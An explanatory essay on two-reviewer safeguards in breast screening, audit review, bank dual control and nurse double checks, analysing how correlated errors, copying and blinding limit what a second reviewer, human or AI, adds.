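# AI as one of two reviewers in medical double reading, financial audit and four-eyes control

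## What is the second reviewer for?

Some decisions take effect only after two reviewers have checked them. In double reading, two radiologists read a screening mammogram, a breast X-ray of a woman without symptoms. In engagement quality review, someone outside the audit team checks the team's main judgments before the firm issues its report on a company's accounts. Under dual control, also called the four-eyes principle, it takes two bank employees to release a large payment. AI can now replace one of the two reviewers or assist one, and it is not obvious that the process still protects against errors as well as it did. Breast screening has by far the best evidence, because screening programmes record each reader's decision and later learn which women had cancer.

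### One mammogram, two readers

BreastScreen Norway, the national programme, invites women aged 50 to 69 for a mammogram every two years. Suppose a woman of 58 attends. One radiologist examines the images and scores each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). A second reader independently scores the same images. If both give only 1s, the screen is negative and she is invited again in two years. If either gives a score of 2 or higher, the case goes to arbitration, which Norwegian radiologists call consensus. The two readers discuss the images and consult a third colleague if they cannot agree. They then either recall the woman for further tests or dismiss the finding.

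Suppose the first reader scores a woman's mammogram 1, and the second scores it 2 because of a faint asymmetry in the left breast. They discuss it and agree that the asymmetry is harmless. Fourteen months later she finds a lump that turns out to be cancer. Radiologists call this an interval cancer, meaning one found after a negative screen and before the next screen is due.

The woman is invented, but the same thing has happened to real women. In *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (2022), Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues followed 487,118 women whom the Norwegian programme screened between 2006 and 2017. Of the 911 interval cancers, 117 arose in women whose mammograms had been flagged by at least one radiologist and then dismissed at arbitration. Another 59 arose in women who had been recalled but whose further tests found nothing.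 In the remaining 735, both radiologists had given a 1. These are joint misses, true cases that both reviewers fail to flag. The term sounds harsher than it should, because reviewers who go back to the earlier mammogram, knowing where the cancer later appeared, can see it in only 20–25% of interval cancers.

The case for a second reader rests on how often one radiologist misses a cancer that the other sees. Screening found 3,024 cancers in these women, and for 697 of them (23%) one of the two radiologists had scored the mammogram as normal. If only one of the two, chosen at random, had read each mammogram, roughly half of those 697 cancers would have gone unflagged.

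Double reading takes a lot of extra work. The two radiologists disagreed on 7.4% of mammograms, and arbitrators dismissed three quarters of those disagreements. They were usually right. Of the 27,008 women whose disagreements were dismissed, 340 (1.3%) turned out to have breast cancer within about two years.

In the United States one radiologist normally reads a mammogram alone, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. The same study notes that British reporting systems let the second reader look up the first reader's result, so British double reading is not always blind. Arbitration rules also vary between centres. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used records from two London centres. One arbitrated only when the readers disagreed, and sent 3.9% of its mammograms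 to arbitration. The other also arbitrated when both readers wanted a recall, and sent 11.3%.

### Counting mistakes on 1,000 women

The Norwegian rates are roughly those of a programme that screens 1,000 women, of whom 8 have cancer. It recalls 40 of the women. Six of those 40 have cancer, and the other two cancers are diagnosed later as interval cancers.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
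| Recalled | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Not recalled | 2 | 958 | 960 |
| Total | 8 | 992 | 1,000 |

Four measures come out of this table:

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the reviewers flag: 6 of 8, or 75%.
- Specificity is the share of sound cases that they correctly leave alone: 958 of 992, or 96.6%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who turn out to have cancer: 6 of 40, or 15%.
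- The recall rate is 40 in 1,000, or 4%.

Even with a specificity of 96.6%, 34 of the 40 recalled women are healthy, because cancer is so rare here. A one-point change in specificity changes the number of healthy women recalled by ten, while finding one more cancer raises sensitivity by 12.5 points. Studies therefore need tens of thousands of women to estimate sensitivity well, but can detect differences in recall with fewer.

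Sensitivity also depends on how long the researchers follow patients and what they count as a case. Warren and colleagues followed women for 39 months and included cancers detected only at the next screening round. Two human readers with arbitration had a sensitivity of 48%. This was lower than the Norwegian figure because the study counted many more cancers that the readers could have missed, not because the readers were worse. Sensitivities from studies with different follow-up are not directly comparable.

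The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) pooled three studies and put the sensitivity of single reading at 75%, against 83% for double reading with arbitration. Among 1,000 women with 7 cancers between them, double reading would find about 6 and single reading about 5. Ten members of the guideline panel voted to call this benefit small, nine voted to call it moderate, and one abstained. The panel recommended double reading only conditionally, in part because nearly all the evidence came from film mammography.

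The effect on false alarms is less clear. In the panel's accuracy studies, 10 fewer healthy women per 1,000 were recalled with double reading, while in its cohort studies about 4 more were. The effect probably depends largely on arbitration. Martiniussen and colleagues cite earlier work in which double reading without arbitration raised the recall rate compared with single reading, while double reading with arbitration lowered it.

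That fits the arbitrators' role, since they see only cases that somebody has already flagged and can drop a recall but never add one. A cancer that only the second reader flags therefore leads to a recall only if the arbitrators agree. Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) states that the arbitrator "cannot increase the sensitivity of the screen reading". In the London data, recalling every woman whom either human reader flagged would have given a specificity of 91.3% and a sensitivity of 55.7%. Arbitration raised specificity to 96.5% but reduced sensitivity to 48.0%, because the arbitrators decided not to recall some women who had cancer.

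### The same structure in audits and payments

An audit team examines a company's accounts and reaches a conclusion about them. Under *AS 1220*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, an engagement quality reviewer then evaluates the team's significant judgments, mainly by talking to the team and reading its files. The firm may let the client use the audit report only after this reviewer agrees. As in screening, the result is held until two reviewers have finished, but here the second starts from the first one's conclusion. The second reviewer also doesn't repeat the audit. Under ISQM 2, the international standard for these reviews, which the Cambodian regulator ACAR publishes, the review is not meant to check whether the whole engagement complied with professional standards.

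For a large payment, one employee enters the transfer and another approves it. *Wire Transfer Internal Controls*, guidance from the NCUA, which regulates American credit unions, adds a third role for larger institutions, a reconciler who compares the records afterwards. A credit union with too few staff may have a board member approve the transfers. The core principles for bank supervision published by the BIS, the central banks' institution in Basel, list segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures as the elements of the "four-eyes principle".

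### Four jobs

These arrangements look alike, but the second person is there for different reasons.

The most obvious purpose of a second reviewer is to catch honest errors. In screening, that is nearly the only purpose, because no radiologist gains anything by overlooking a tumour. The second reader has to see what the first did not, and people differ a lot in this. Duijm and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, studied eight Dutch radiologists in 28 pairings. Double reading with discussion found 37 additional cancers, and two specialised breast radiologists accounted for 25 of them. The European panel concluded that double reading helps more where readers have less experience.

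Banks care about honest errors too, but the Basel principles place the four-eyes rule among controls against misuse such as fraud, embezzlement and unauthorised trading. The second person is there as a deterrent, because an employee who wants to steal must now recruit an accomplice or deceive a colleague. The Massachusetts Comptroller's *Fraud Awareness Spotlight* says that state agencies meet the requirement if they can document that at least two individuals took part in a transaction, so the second person need not have found anything. A second signatory may deter theft without ever catching a thief, whereas a second radiologist who never caught a cancer would be a waste of money.

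The second reviewer's third job is to share responsibility, though institutions disagree about whether they want this. When two Norwegian radiologists dismiss a finding together, neither has made the decision alone. Under American audit rules, however, the engagement partner, who leads the audit, remains responsible for it whatever the reviewer does, and the reviewer may not make decisions for the team. A second reviewer can also reassure patients. The European panel cites interviews with 48 French women, 27 of whom had chosen the organised screening programme. They considered it trustworthy because a second radiologist checks the negative mammograms, although they had no way of knowing that radiologist's error rate.

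Finally, reviewers train and calibrate each other. Because every mammogram gets two scores, a programme can continually compare its radiologists at no extra cost. Public Health England wants arbitrators to read more than 5,000 films a year, take part in assessment clinics, and review interval cancers as well as their own and their team's results. Of the second reviewer's jobs, this is the easiest to lose by accident, because a programme that hands half of its readings to software must either employ fewer readers or let each of them practise less. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as they stood in July 2026, suggest that each reader read between 3,500 and 11,000 mammograms a year, though on very weak evidence. The median radiologist in the Norwegian data read 2,992.

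A second reviewer can catch errors, take responsibility for the outcome and deter theft, and an AI system may do one of these without doing another. Software that marks suspicious shadows on a scan catches errors, and might do so better than a tired colleague, but it bears no responsibility for the outcome. Whether an AI system deters theft depends on who can change its settings. Hospitals, audit firms and banks use second reviewers for different purposes, so whether AI can replace the second reviewer depends on the setting.

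### Where the AI can enter

The shortage of radiologists gives screening programmes a practical reason to try AI as one of the two readers. Warren and colleagues put the British shortage of clinical radiologists at 30%, with a forecast of 40% by 2028, and double reading uses two readers where one might be enough. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) covers 13 studies with about a million examinations. These studies use four basic designs, some of which programmes can combine.

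When AI replaces one of the two readers, a human and the AI system judge the mammogram separately, and humans arbitrate when the two differ. The system produces a score, so somebody has to choose an operating threshold, the score above which it flags a case. A lower threshold flags more cancers but also more healthy women. Arbitration protects specificity, but a few studies left it out and recalled every woman whom either the human or the AI flagged.

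When AI **joins as a third reader**, both radiologists stay and its result counts as an additional vote. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, tested both this arrangement and replacing a radiologist with AI. Adding a third reader saves no readings, so it appeals mainly to programmes that want to find more cancers and can staff the extra arbitration.

In triage, the AI score determines how many humans, if any, read a mammogram. Some designs clear the lowest-scoring mammograms without a human reading, and some also automatically recall women with the highest scores. MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, used a more cautious design in which one radiologist read each mammogram with a score from 1 to 9 and two read each mammogram with a score of 10.

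In **decision support**, the software shows its marks or scores to a radiologist during the reading, but its output does not count as a separate reading. MASAI also did this for examinations with higher scores, so the trial tested triage and decision support together.

Official guidelines on using AI to read mammograms seem to conflict. The European Commission's current guidelines suggest giving AI support to both radiologists in double reading, and suggest not replacing double reading with a single AI-supported radiologist. The Commission's panel rated the evidence for both suggestions as very low certainty. AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI* reports that ten Italian scientific societies want AI to decide which mammograms get one reader and which get two.

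If the first radiologist overlooks a cancer that is visible on the 58-year-old woman's mammogram, her chance of a recall depends on how AI is used. If AI has replaced the second reader, only its score can still lead to a recall. Under triage, she may have no second reader, because a low AI score sent her mammogram to one radiologist. With decision support, two radiologists still read her mammogram, but both see the same AI marks, and the absence of a mark on the cancer may reassure them both. If AI is added as a third reader, she loses nothing, provided that the two radiologists read as carefully as before.

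To decide which of these she should want, she needs to know whether the pair still catches what one reviewer misses. She can't learn this from the AI's accuracy alone. A system as good as a radiologist adds nothing to the pair's sensitivity if it overlooks the same cancers, while a somewhat worse one could add a great deal if it overlooks different ones.

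## How much does a second reviewer add if both can make the same mistake?

Suppose two hypothetical readers examine the same 100 cancers, each with a sensitivity of 80%. The first misses 20, and the second can add something only on those 20 because the first has already flagged the rest. If the two readers' mistakes are unrelated, the second catches 16 of the 20 and the pair misses 4. If they always miss the same cancers, the second catches none of the 20, and the programme pays for a second reader without detecting any more cancers.

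### The joint-miss formula

A reader's miss rate is 1 minus the sensitivity. If two readers have miss rates m1 and m2 and their mistakes are independent, the pair misses a share m1·m2 of the cancers. With miss rates of 20% each, that is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%.

To allow for overlap, write a 1 for each cancer that a reader misses and a 0 for each one the reader catches. The error correlation r is the ordinary correlation between the two readers' columns of ones and zeros. If a share m of a column's entries are ones, its standard deviation is √(m(1−m)). A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and the covariance here is just the joint-miss rate minus m1·m2. Rearranging gives:

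joint-miss rate = m1·m2 + r·√(m1(1−m1)·m2(1−m2))

*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent formula in terms of sensitivities. If each reader catches 80% of cancers, the square root is 16%, so every 0.1 of correlation (r) between their misses adds 1.6 percentage points to the share of cancers both miss. Together they catch 96% of cancers at r = 0, 91.2% at r = 0.3 and 80% at r = 1.

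At r = 0.3 the second reader still catches 80 of the 100 cancers, but catches 86% of those the first reader caught and only 56% of those the first reader missed. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same pattern for any two tests whose results are positively dependent.

The formula shows when a weaker second reader is the better choice. Suppose a programme has a first reader with 80% sensitivity and two candidates for second reader. A candidate with 70% sensitivity, whose mistakes are unrelated to the first reader's, raises the pair's sensitivity to 94%. A candidate with 85% sensitivity and an error correlation of 0.5 with the first reader raises it to about 90%. The 85% candidate is the better choice only if that correlation is below about 0.21.

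The correlation can also be negative. Two readers who each catch 80% of cancers but never miss the same one have r = −0.25, and together they find every cancer. The correlation can reach 1 only if the two readers' miss rates are equal, because otherwise the worse reader must miss some cancers that the better one catches. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives the general upper limit on r, which works out to 0.84 for miss rates of 20% and 15%.

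Fanshawe and colleagues apply the formula to a stool test for hidden blood, which 1,309 patients with symptoms took twice. Ten of them had colorectal cancer, and the first test detected nine. If the two tests' errors were independent, the second should have raised the sensitivity from 90% to 99%. Instead, it missed the same patient and added 48 false alarms. Among the cancer patients, the correlation between the two tests' results was 0.67. Ten patients are far too few to estimate this precisely, but it would be surprising if repeating the same test gave independent errors.

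### Hard cases and copied answers

Two reviewers can miss the same case because it is hard for both of them, or because one followed the other's judgment. The formula above does not distinguish these two causes, though they need different remedies.

Two readers can miss the same cancers because some cancers are hard for both to see. Suppose that 80 of the 100 cancers are plain and each reader misses 5% of them, while 20 are faint and each reader misses 80% of those. Each reader still misses 20% overall. Neither sees the other's answer, and their mistakes are unrelated within each kind of cancer. Both readers miss about 13 cancers, nearly all of them faint, compared with 4 if their mistakes were unrelated across all 100. The pair catches 87%, and r is 0.56. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) examines hidden features of this kind and finds that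 the overlap is greatest when a yes-or-no feature strongly affects both tests.

Faintness makes the second reader less useful only if it affects both readers. If the second reader is replaced by one who misses 20% of the plain cancers and 20% of the faint ones, the pair again catches 96% of cancers. The new reader is no better overall, but faintness no longer predicts what they will miss. This is the main reason to hope that a machine could be a better partner than another human, but it depends on the machine struggling with different cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a proposal for auditing the overlap between clinicians' and language models' errors, cites mammography evidence that the hard cases are partly the same for humans and machines.

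With influence, the second reader sees the first reader's verdict. Suppose that with probability c the second reader simply repeats it, and otherwise reads the mammogram independently. When the first reader has missed a cancer, the second misses it too either by copying, with probability c, or by reading it independently and overlooking it, with probability (1−c)·m2. So:

joint-miss rate = m1·(c + (1−c)·m2)

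Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of errors, and the second is certain to repeat half of the first's misses (c = 0.5) and has the usual 20% chance of missing each of the rest. Both then miss 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 12% of errors, so the pair catches 88%.

For more than four decades, engineers who estimate human error in nuclear power plants have used the same equation to calculate how likely an operator is to fail at a task after failing at the previous one. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) lists its five levels of dependence, with copying probabilities of 0, 5%, 14%, 50% and 100%. The example above uses the 50% level, which the engineers call "high dependence". The THERP handbook gave no documented basis for these values and recommended revising them, but practitioners never did. Yang and Park tried to estimate them from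 student operators on a reactor simulator. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%, each based on only one or two joint failures. The equation is sound, but 50% is not a measured value, least of all for a reviewer checking somebody else's work.

Whaley and Kelly (2012) give better guidance on when to expect copying in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, written for the same industry. They consider a second checker likely to be dependent if the checker stands over the operator's shoulder, the two know and trust each other, and the check does not use a form. A different crew or a long delay does not guarantee independence, because people in one organisation can share a wrong belief. New information breaks the dependence, provided that it changes the second person's understanding of the situation and they do not explain it away.

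Copying is hard to detect from readers' results alone. When both readers have the same miss rate, a copying probability of 0.5 produces an error correlation of exactly 0.5, but so would a suitable mix of plain and faint cancers. The second reader's sensitivity stays at 80%, so reviewing that reader's results would not reveal the copying. To separate the two causes, researchers have to compare readings made with and without sight of the first verdict. Blind reading removes copying but does not help with faint cancers, for which the programme needs a second reader with different weaknesses. Following an AI system's first verdict against the evidence is called automation bias, and even a system with usefully different weaknesses offers little protection if the human defers to it.

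### Three ways to combine two verdicts

So far, a flag from either reviewer has counted as a catch. Dual control in a bank is a version of this either-flags rule, since one refusal stops the payment. An institution can instead act only when both reviewers flag a case, or send disputed cases to arbitration.

The table applies these rules to 10,000 hypothetical women, 80 of whom have cancer. Each reader flags 80% of the women with cancer and 5% of the others. Arbitrators review only the women flagged by exactly one reader, and they recall 75% of those with cancer and 20% of those without. The correlation r is the same among women with and without cancer.

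| Rule | Cancers found, r = 0 | False alarms, r = 0 | Cancers found, r = 0.3 | False alarms, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 64 | 496 | 64 | 496 |
| Either flags | 77 | 967 | 73 | 826 |
| Both must flag | 51 | 25 | 55 | 166 |
| Arbitration | 70 | 213 | 68 | 298 |

Acting on a flag from either reader finds the most cancers but nearly doubles the false alarms if the readers' mistakes are unrelated. Requiring both readers to flag a case almost eliminates false alarms, but the pair then finds fewer cancers than one reader alone. Adding a reviewer can never raise sensitivity when both must flag a case, however good the added reviewer is.

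Arbitration does better than a single reader on both counts, but this depends on the arbitrators. If they recalled only half of the disputed cancers, the pair would find 64 at either correlation, the same as one reader. That is a real risk, because a cancer that one competent reader has missed is probably harder than average to spot.

Correlated errors have opposite effects under the first two rules. When either reader's flag is enough, shared misses leave more cancers undetected, but shared false alarms reduce unnecessary recalls, since two readers who flag the same healthy woman recall one woman instead of two. When both must flag, shared misses leave fewer cancers undetected than misses spread across different women, but shared false alarms lead to unnecessary recalls.

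### One correlation for true cases, another for sound ones

The table used the same r for missed cancers and false alarms, but reviewers who miss the same cancers don't necessarily raise the same false alarms. In the stool-test data, the correlation was 0.67 among patients with cancer and 0.48 among those without.

Software that detects AI-written text provides a much larger example. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran two detectors of different design on 1.77 million English web pages collected before 2022, when AI text was so rare online that they counted every flag as a false alarm. The two detectors jointly flagged 5,278 pages, against 5,422 expected by chance, a correlation of −0.002. Judged by these false alarms alone, the detectors would have seemed independent, but they tended to miss the same texts on RAID, a collection known to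 be AI-generated, where the correlation between their misses was 0.27.

Visokay and colleagues also tested a commercial detector from the company that made one of the other two detectors. It missed 4% of the RAID texts that the company's open model caught, but 36% of those that the open model missed. The correlation between their errors was 0.43. The open model missed 28% of the texts, so the commercial one must have missed about 13%. If their errors had been unrelated, the two would have missed the same text less than 4% of the time, but they did so about 10% of the time. The researchers left the commercial detector out of their main estimate because treating it as independent would have counted the same evidence twice.

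Combining cases with and without disease in one error correlation can hide shared misses. Suppose 1,000 women include 10 with cancer, two readers miss the same 2 cancers, and each independently flags a random 5% of the healthy women by mistake. The second reader finds no additional cancer, yet the correlation between the readers' errors across all 1,000 women is only about 0.04, because their mostly separate false alarms far outnumber the two shared misses.

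Pooling fake and genuine images can also create a correlation that exists in neither group. Suppose half the images in a set are fake, and two reviewers each catch 30% of the fakes and wrongly flag 10% of the genuine images. Even if their errors are unrelated within each half, the pooled correlation is about 0.38, because both do badly on fakes and well on genuine images. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which compared people with four AI models at spotting synthetic legal evidence, is hard to interpret for this reason. Across 999 images, the correlation in correct answers was 0.26–0.34 between humans and any one model, and 0.66–0.84 between models. The models may well share blind spots, but some of the gap could arise because they tend to favour the same answer.

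Simple agreement is an even worse measure. Two readers with the accuracy assumed in the table would agree on about 90% of mammograms even if their errors were unrelated, mostly because both would pass the same healthy women.

### The misses nobody finds

To calculate the correlation between the reviewers' errors among true cases, a researcher needs to know how many of those cases both reviewers missed. This is usually the worst-recorded number in the data. If neither reader flags a woman, the researcher learns of her cancer only if somebody diagnoses it later.

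Suppose there are 1,000 cancers, two 80% readers and a true correlation of 0.3. Both readers catch 688, each catches another 112 alone, and 88 escape both. How independent the readers look depends on how many of those 88 eventually come to light:

| Joint misses later diagnosed | Apparent sensitivity of each reader | Apparent sensitivity of the pair | Apparent r |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 88 | 80% | 91.2% | 0.30 |
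| 44 | 83.7% | 95.4% | 0.14 |
| None | 87.7% | 100% | −0.14 |

Without follow-up, cancers that both readers miss are left out of the count. The two readers then seem to complement each other perfectly, and each reader's sensitivity looks higher than it is because the denominator is too small.

Two tests can miss many of the same cases. Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010), in *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, cite a breast screening trial in which both screening tests missed 81 of 335 cancers that also did not surface in the usual year of follow-up. The investigators learned of these cancers only because they had planned extra follow-up. Leaving such cancers out of the count inflates the tests' measured accuracy. Glueck, Lamb and colleagues (2009), in *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests*, calculated that this inflation can differ between the two tests,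 so a trial may pick the worse test.

Statistical methods can't fully solve this problem. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2014) point out in *A two-stage Bayesian method for estimating accuracy and disease prevalence* that the data do not determine the disease rate among people who test negative twice unless the researcher adds assumptions. The simplest assumption is that the two tests err independently. In the example, this would give 112 × 112 / 688, or about 18 joint misses, when the true number is 88. It also takes for granted that the errors are unrelated, which is what the researcher needs to find out. Böhning and Patilea (2008) worked on the same problem in *A capture-recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests*. Fanshawe and colleagues describe one of the resulting methods, which assumes that the two tests are equally strongly associated in sick and healthy people. This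 assumption is weaker, but it would have been wrong for the two text detectors, whose errors were correlated on AI text but unrelated on human text.

Counting cancers found during follow-up can also make the correlation too high, because most interval cancers were not visible on the earlier mammogram. Adding 40 invisible cancers to the 1,000 above and counting them as joint misses raises the correlation from 0.30 to 0.39. Correlations, like sensitivities, are therefore hard to compare between studies with different follow-up.

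The direct remedy is to verify a random sample of the cases that both reviewers passed. A bank could do this with payments, though it would take some staff time. A screening programme can't biopsy women whose mammograms look normal, so it has to wait for cancers to appear. Few institutions are under pressure to do either. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* found no reporting standard for clinical AI that requires developers to show how far its errors overlap with clinicians' on the same cases. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* says that test manufacturers typically don't report dependence between tests either, and that analysts often assume independence both for this reason and because it simplifies the mathematics.

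## How independent were two human reviewers to begin with?

The fair baseline for an AI second reader is the correlation between two radiologists' errors, because the AI would replace one of them. No programme has a fully independent reader, and radiologists miss some of the same cancers. If an AI system's misses correlated with a radiologist's at 0.3, that would be high only if two radiologists' misses correlated less. The correlation between two radiologists is hard to establish.

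### Two readers who can't see each other's answers

The most useful data come from England. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) covers 401,682 women whose mammograms two readers had judged blind. Among the women with cancer, both readers wanted a recall in 3,251 cases, only the first reader in 262 and only the second in 418. The second reader thus added 12% to the 3,513 cancers the first reader had flagged.

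How many cancers both readers missed depends on which cancers count. Quinn and colleagues include every cancer diagnosed up to and including the next screening round, about three years later. On that definition both readers missed 2,925, but many of those tumours were probably invisible, or not there at all, when the readers looked. The correlations below follow from the study's counts:

| Cancers counted | Missed by both | Error correlation |
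|---|---|---|
| Found at this screen, before the next one, or at the next one | 2,925 | 0.80 |
| Found at this screen or before the next one | 421 | 0.46 |
| As above, but only joint misses visible in hindsight | about 95 | about 0.13 |

The second row assumes that neither reader had flagged any of the women whose cancers were found only at the next round. If readers had flagged some of them, the correlation would be higher than 0.46. The third row is rougher still, because it relies on the estimate that 20–25% of interval cancers are visible in hindsight.

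The human baseline is therefore somewhere between 0.13 and 0.80, a range too wide to be very useful. The middle figure is probably the best one to use, because many screening studies count cancers only up to the next screen. On that count, the second reader caught 93% of the cancers that the first had caught, but only half of those that the first had missed. If their misses had been unrelated, both readers would have missed about 130 cancers instead of 421.

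False alarms are firmer evidence because they depend much less on follow-up. Both readers flagged 9,416 of the women without cancer, compared with about 660 expected if their errors were unrelated, and the correlation between their false alarms is 0.56. The readers had not copied each other, so something in the images must have led both to flag the same healthy women, presumably harmless features that look suspicious to most mammogram readers.

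### When the second reader knows the first answer

Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues measured the effect of blinding in *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (2014). They studied a screening programme in the south of the Netherlands that recalled every woman whom either reader flagged. From July 2009 to July 2011, the programme alternated each month between blinded and non-blinded reading. The researchers then followed the women for two years to find interval cancers.

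| | Blinded | Not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 44,491 | 42,996 |
| Programme sensitivity | 83% | 76% |
| Recall rate | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Women recalled without having cancer | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.4 | 6.5 |

When second readers knew the first reader's answer, the programme missed 24% of cancers, compared with 17% when they did not. Blinding led to about five more recalls for each extra cancer found. The difference in cancers found per 1,000 women could be chance (p = 0.14), but the difference in sensitivity, which also takes account of interval cancers, is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.01). The researchers alternated blinded and unblinded months instead of randomising women, but women screened in alternate months probably don't differ much.

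In this programme, the first reader's flag was enough for a recall, so the second reader could change the result only for women the first had passed. The lower sensitivity therefore suggests that second readers were accepting their colleagues' "normal" readings.

In England, second readers seem to copy a first reader's decision to recall a woman, but not a decision to pass her. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blinded and unblinded second readers across 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screen, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. Unblinded second readers would produce this gap if they simply repeated the recall about one time in six and otherwise read as usual. When the first reader had passed the woman, the second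 wanted a recall in 2.3% of cases, whether blinded or not.

Copied recalls do harm in England because a recall that both readers agree on usually skips arbitration. Centres with unblinded second readers recalled 4.16% of women, against 3.96% at centres with blinded ones, and a smaller share of the recalled women had cancer (20.6% against 22.1%). Sensitivity was almost the same (82.6% against 82.4%). Some of the difference in recall probably comes from the centres themselves, because first readers, who have no earlier decision to copy, also recalled more women where the second reader was unblinded (5.35% against 5.09%). The estimate of how often second readers agreed with a recall is more convincing, because the statistical model allowed for differences between centres and between readers.

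It isn't clear why Dutch readers deferred to a first reader's "normal" and English readers didn't. A Dutch second reader who flagged a woman the first reader had called normal sent her for tests, whereas an English one only sent her to arbitration. Arbitration may make it easier to disagree, but neither study tested this. It also reduces the benefit of blinding. Cooper and colleagues describe a later analysis by the Dutch team, in which a third reader looked back at the disagreements and decided which women to recall. Blinding's advantage in sensitivity shrank from more than 7 percentage points to about 3.

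Copying explains little of the agreement between readers, even in the English data. Second readers who couldn't see the first reader's decision still wanted to recall about 70% of the women the first reader had flagged, and only about 2% of the rest.

### Reading in the opposite order

Two readers might also miss the same cancers because they tire at the same point. In England, readers work through mammograms in batches, normally in the same order. If attention fades, both are least alert for the women at the end of the batch.

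Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested a low-cost remedy: one reader went through a batch forwards and the other backwards, so that each would be fresh for different women. The trial included 1,194,147 women at 46 English centres, and software randomly assigned each batch to the intervention or control group. In the control group both readers used the same order, sometimes both backwards, so that they couldn't tell which group a batch belonged to.

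The intervention made no detectable difference to cancer detection. Centres found cancer in 0.88% of women in the intervention group and 0.87% in the control group, and the confidence interval excludes a gain of more than about 4 cancers per 10,000 women. Recalls and disagreements between readers hardly changed either. The result was the same at the 16 centres whose systems hid the first reader's decision from the second, so seeing that decision probably did not mask an effect.

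The remedy failed because there was no fatigue effect for it to correct. The share of women recalled fell from 6.4% at the start of a batch to 4.6% by the 40th case, but readers were about as likely to detect a cancer in the 40th case as in the first. A later paper, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, also reports that performance mostly improved with time on task. It suggests that radiologists avoid the decline seen in radar operators partly because they can look at a mammogram for as long as they want.

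A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so the trial can't rule out fatigue in longer sessions. It also doesn't show that the readers were independent, because reversing the order doesn't remove other sources of shared mistakes.

### Nurses who check each other's doses

In many hospitals two nurses must verify a dose before one of them gives it. Policies often call for an independent check, in which each nurse separately confirms the patient, drug, dose, time and route. In a "primed" check, one nurse tells the other what to expect.

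Most double checks in hospitals are primed. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a study in which researchers watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses to over 1,500 children in one hospital. Hospital policy required an independent double check for nearly 70% of the doses. Nurses made a truly independent check in 1% of cases and shared information in 93%. Double-checking was not associated with fewer or less serious errors. This is good evidence that primed checks add little, but it can't show whether independent checks work, because there were almost none to study.

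Written policy may be part of the problem. Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, read the policies of 82 English hospital trusts. Of these, 63% called for an independent check, but only 26% gave further detail on how to do one or why independence matters. One medication safety officer suspected that nurses give away the answer by asking "can you check this morphine?" rather than "what is this?"

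Until recently there was little evidence that even a proper independent check helps. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies, mostly observational. According to Halligan and colleagues, only three were of good quality, and just one of those linked double-checking to fewer errors. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), a small simulation, found that pairs of nurses caught planted errors more often than single nurses, though most pairs still missed them.

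A larger simulation trial from 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, compared single checks with independent double checks. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals gave medicines in two-hour sessions that included planted errors, and each nurse worked under both conditions. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double checks caught 77.7%, an improvement of 11% after statistical adjustment.

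That is a real but modest gain. Two nurses who each caught 66.3% of errors and made unrelated mistakes would together catch about 89%. The shortfall implies an error correlation of about 0.49 if both worked as carefully in pairs as they did alone, but they probably didn't. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they went first in a double check. Psychologists call this reduced effort on a shared task social loafing. If loafing explained the whole shortfall, each nurse's detection rate would have fallen from 66% to about 53%. We can't tell from the pair's overall result how much of the shortfall came from lower effort and how much from overlapping mistakes.

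Social loafing is a different problem from copying, and blinding doesn't solve it, because even a first checker with no earlier answer to copy may make less effort knowing that somebody else will check. The effect also seems to depend on the checker's experience. Experienced nurses went from 63.2% alone to 82.5% with an independent double check, while early-career nurses went from 73.0% to 67.0%, though that fall could be due to chance.

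Westbrook, who worked on the trial, argues that hospitals should stop making double checks mandatory, and cites a finding that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors in pairs than alone. That figure must refer to each nurse's individual performance, since the pairs together caught more errors than nurses working alone. The better argument is that an independent check added about five minutes to each set of medicines, and nurses told the researchers that it wasn't feasible on a busy ward. Westbrook also cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped mandatory checks and saw no rise in errors or deaths among 4,417 children over 40 months. We would expect that result if most of the checks it dropped were primed.

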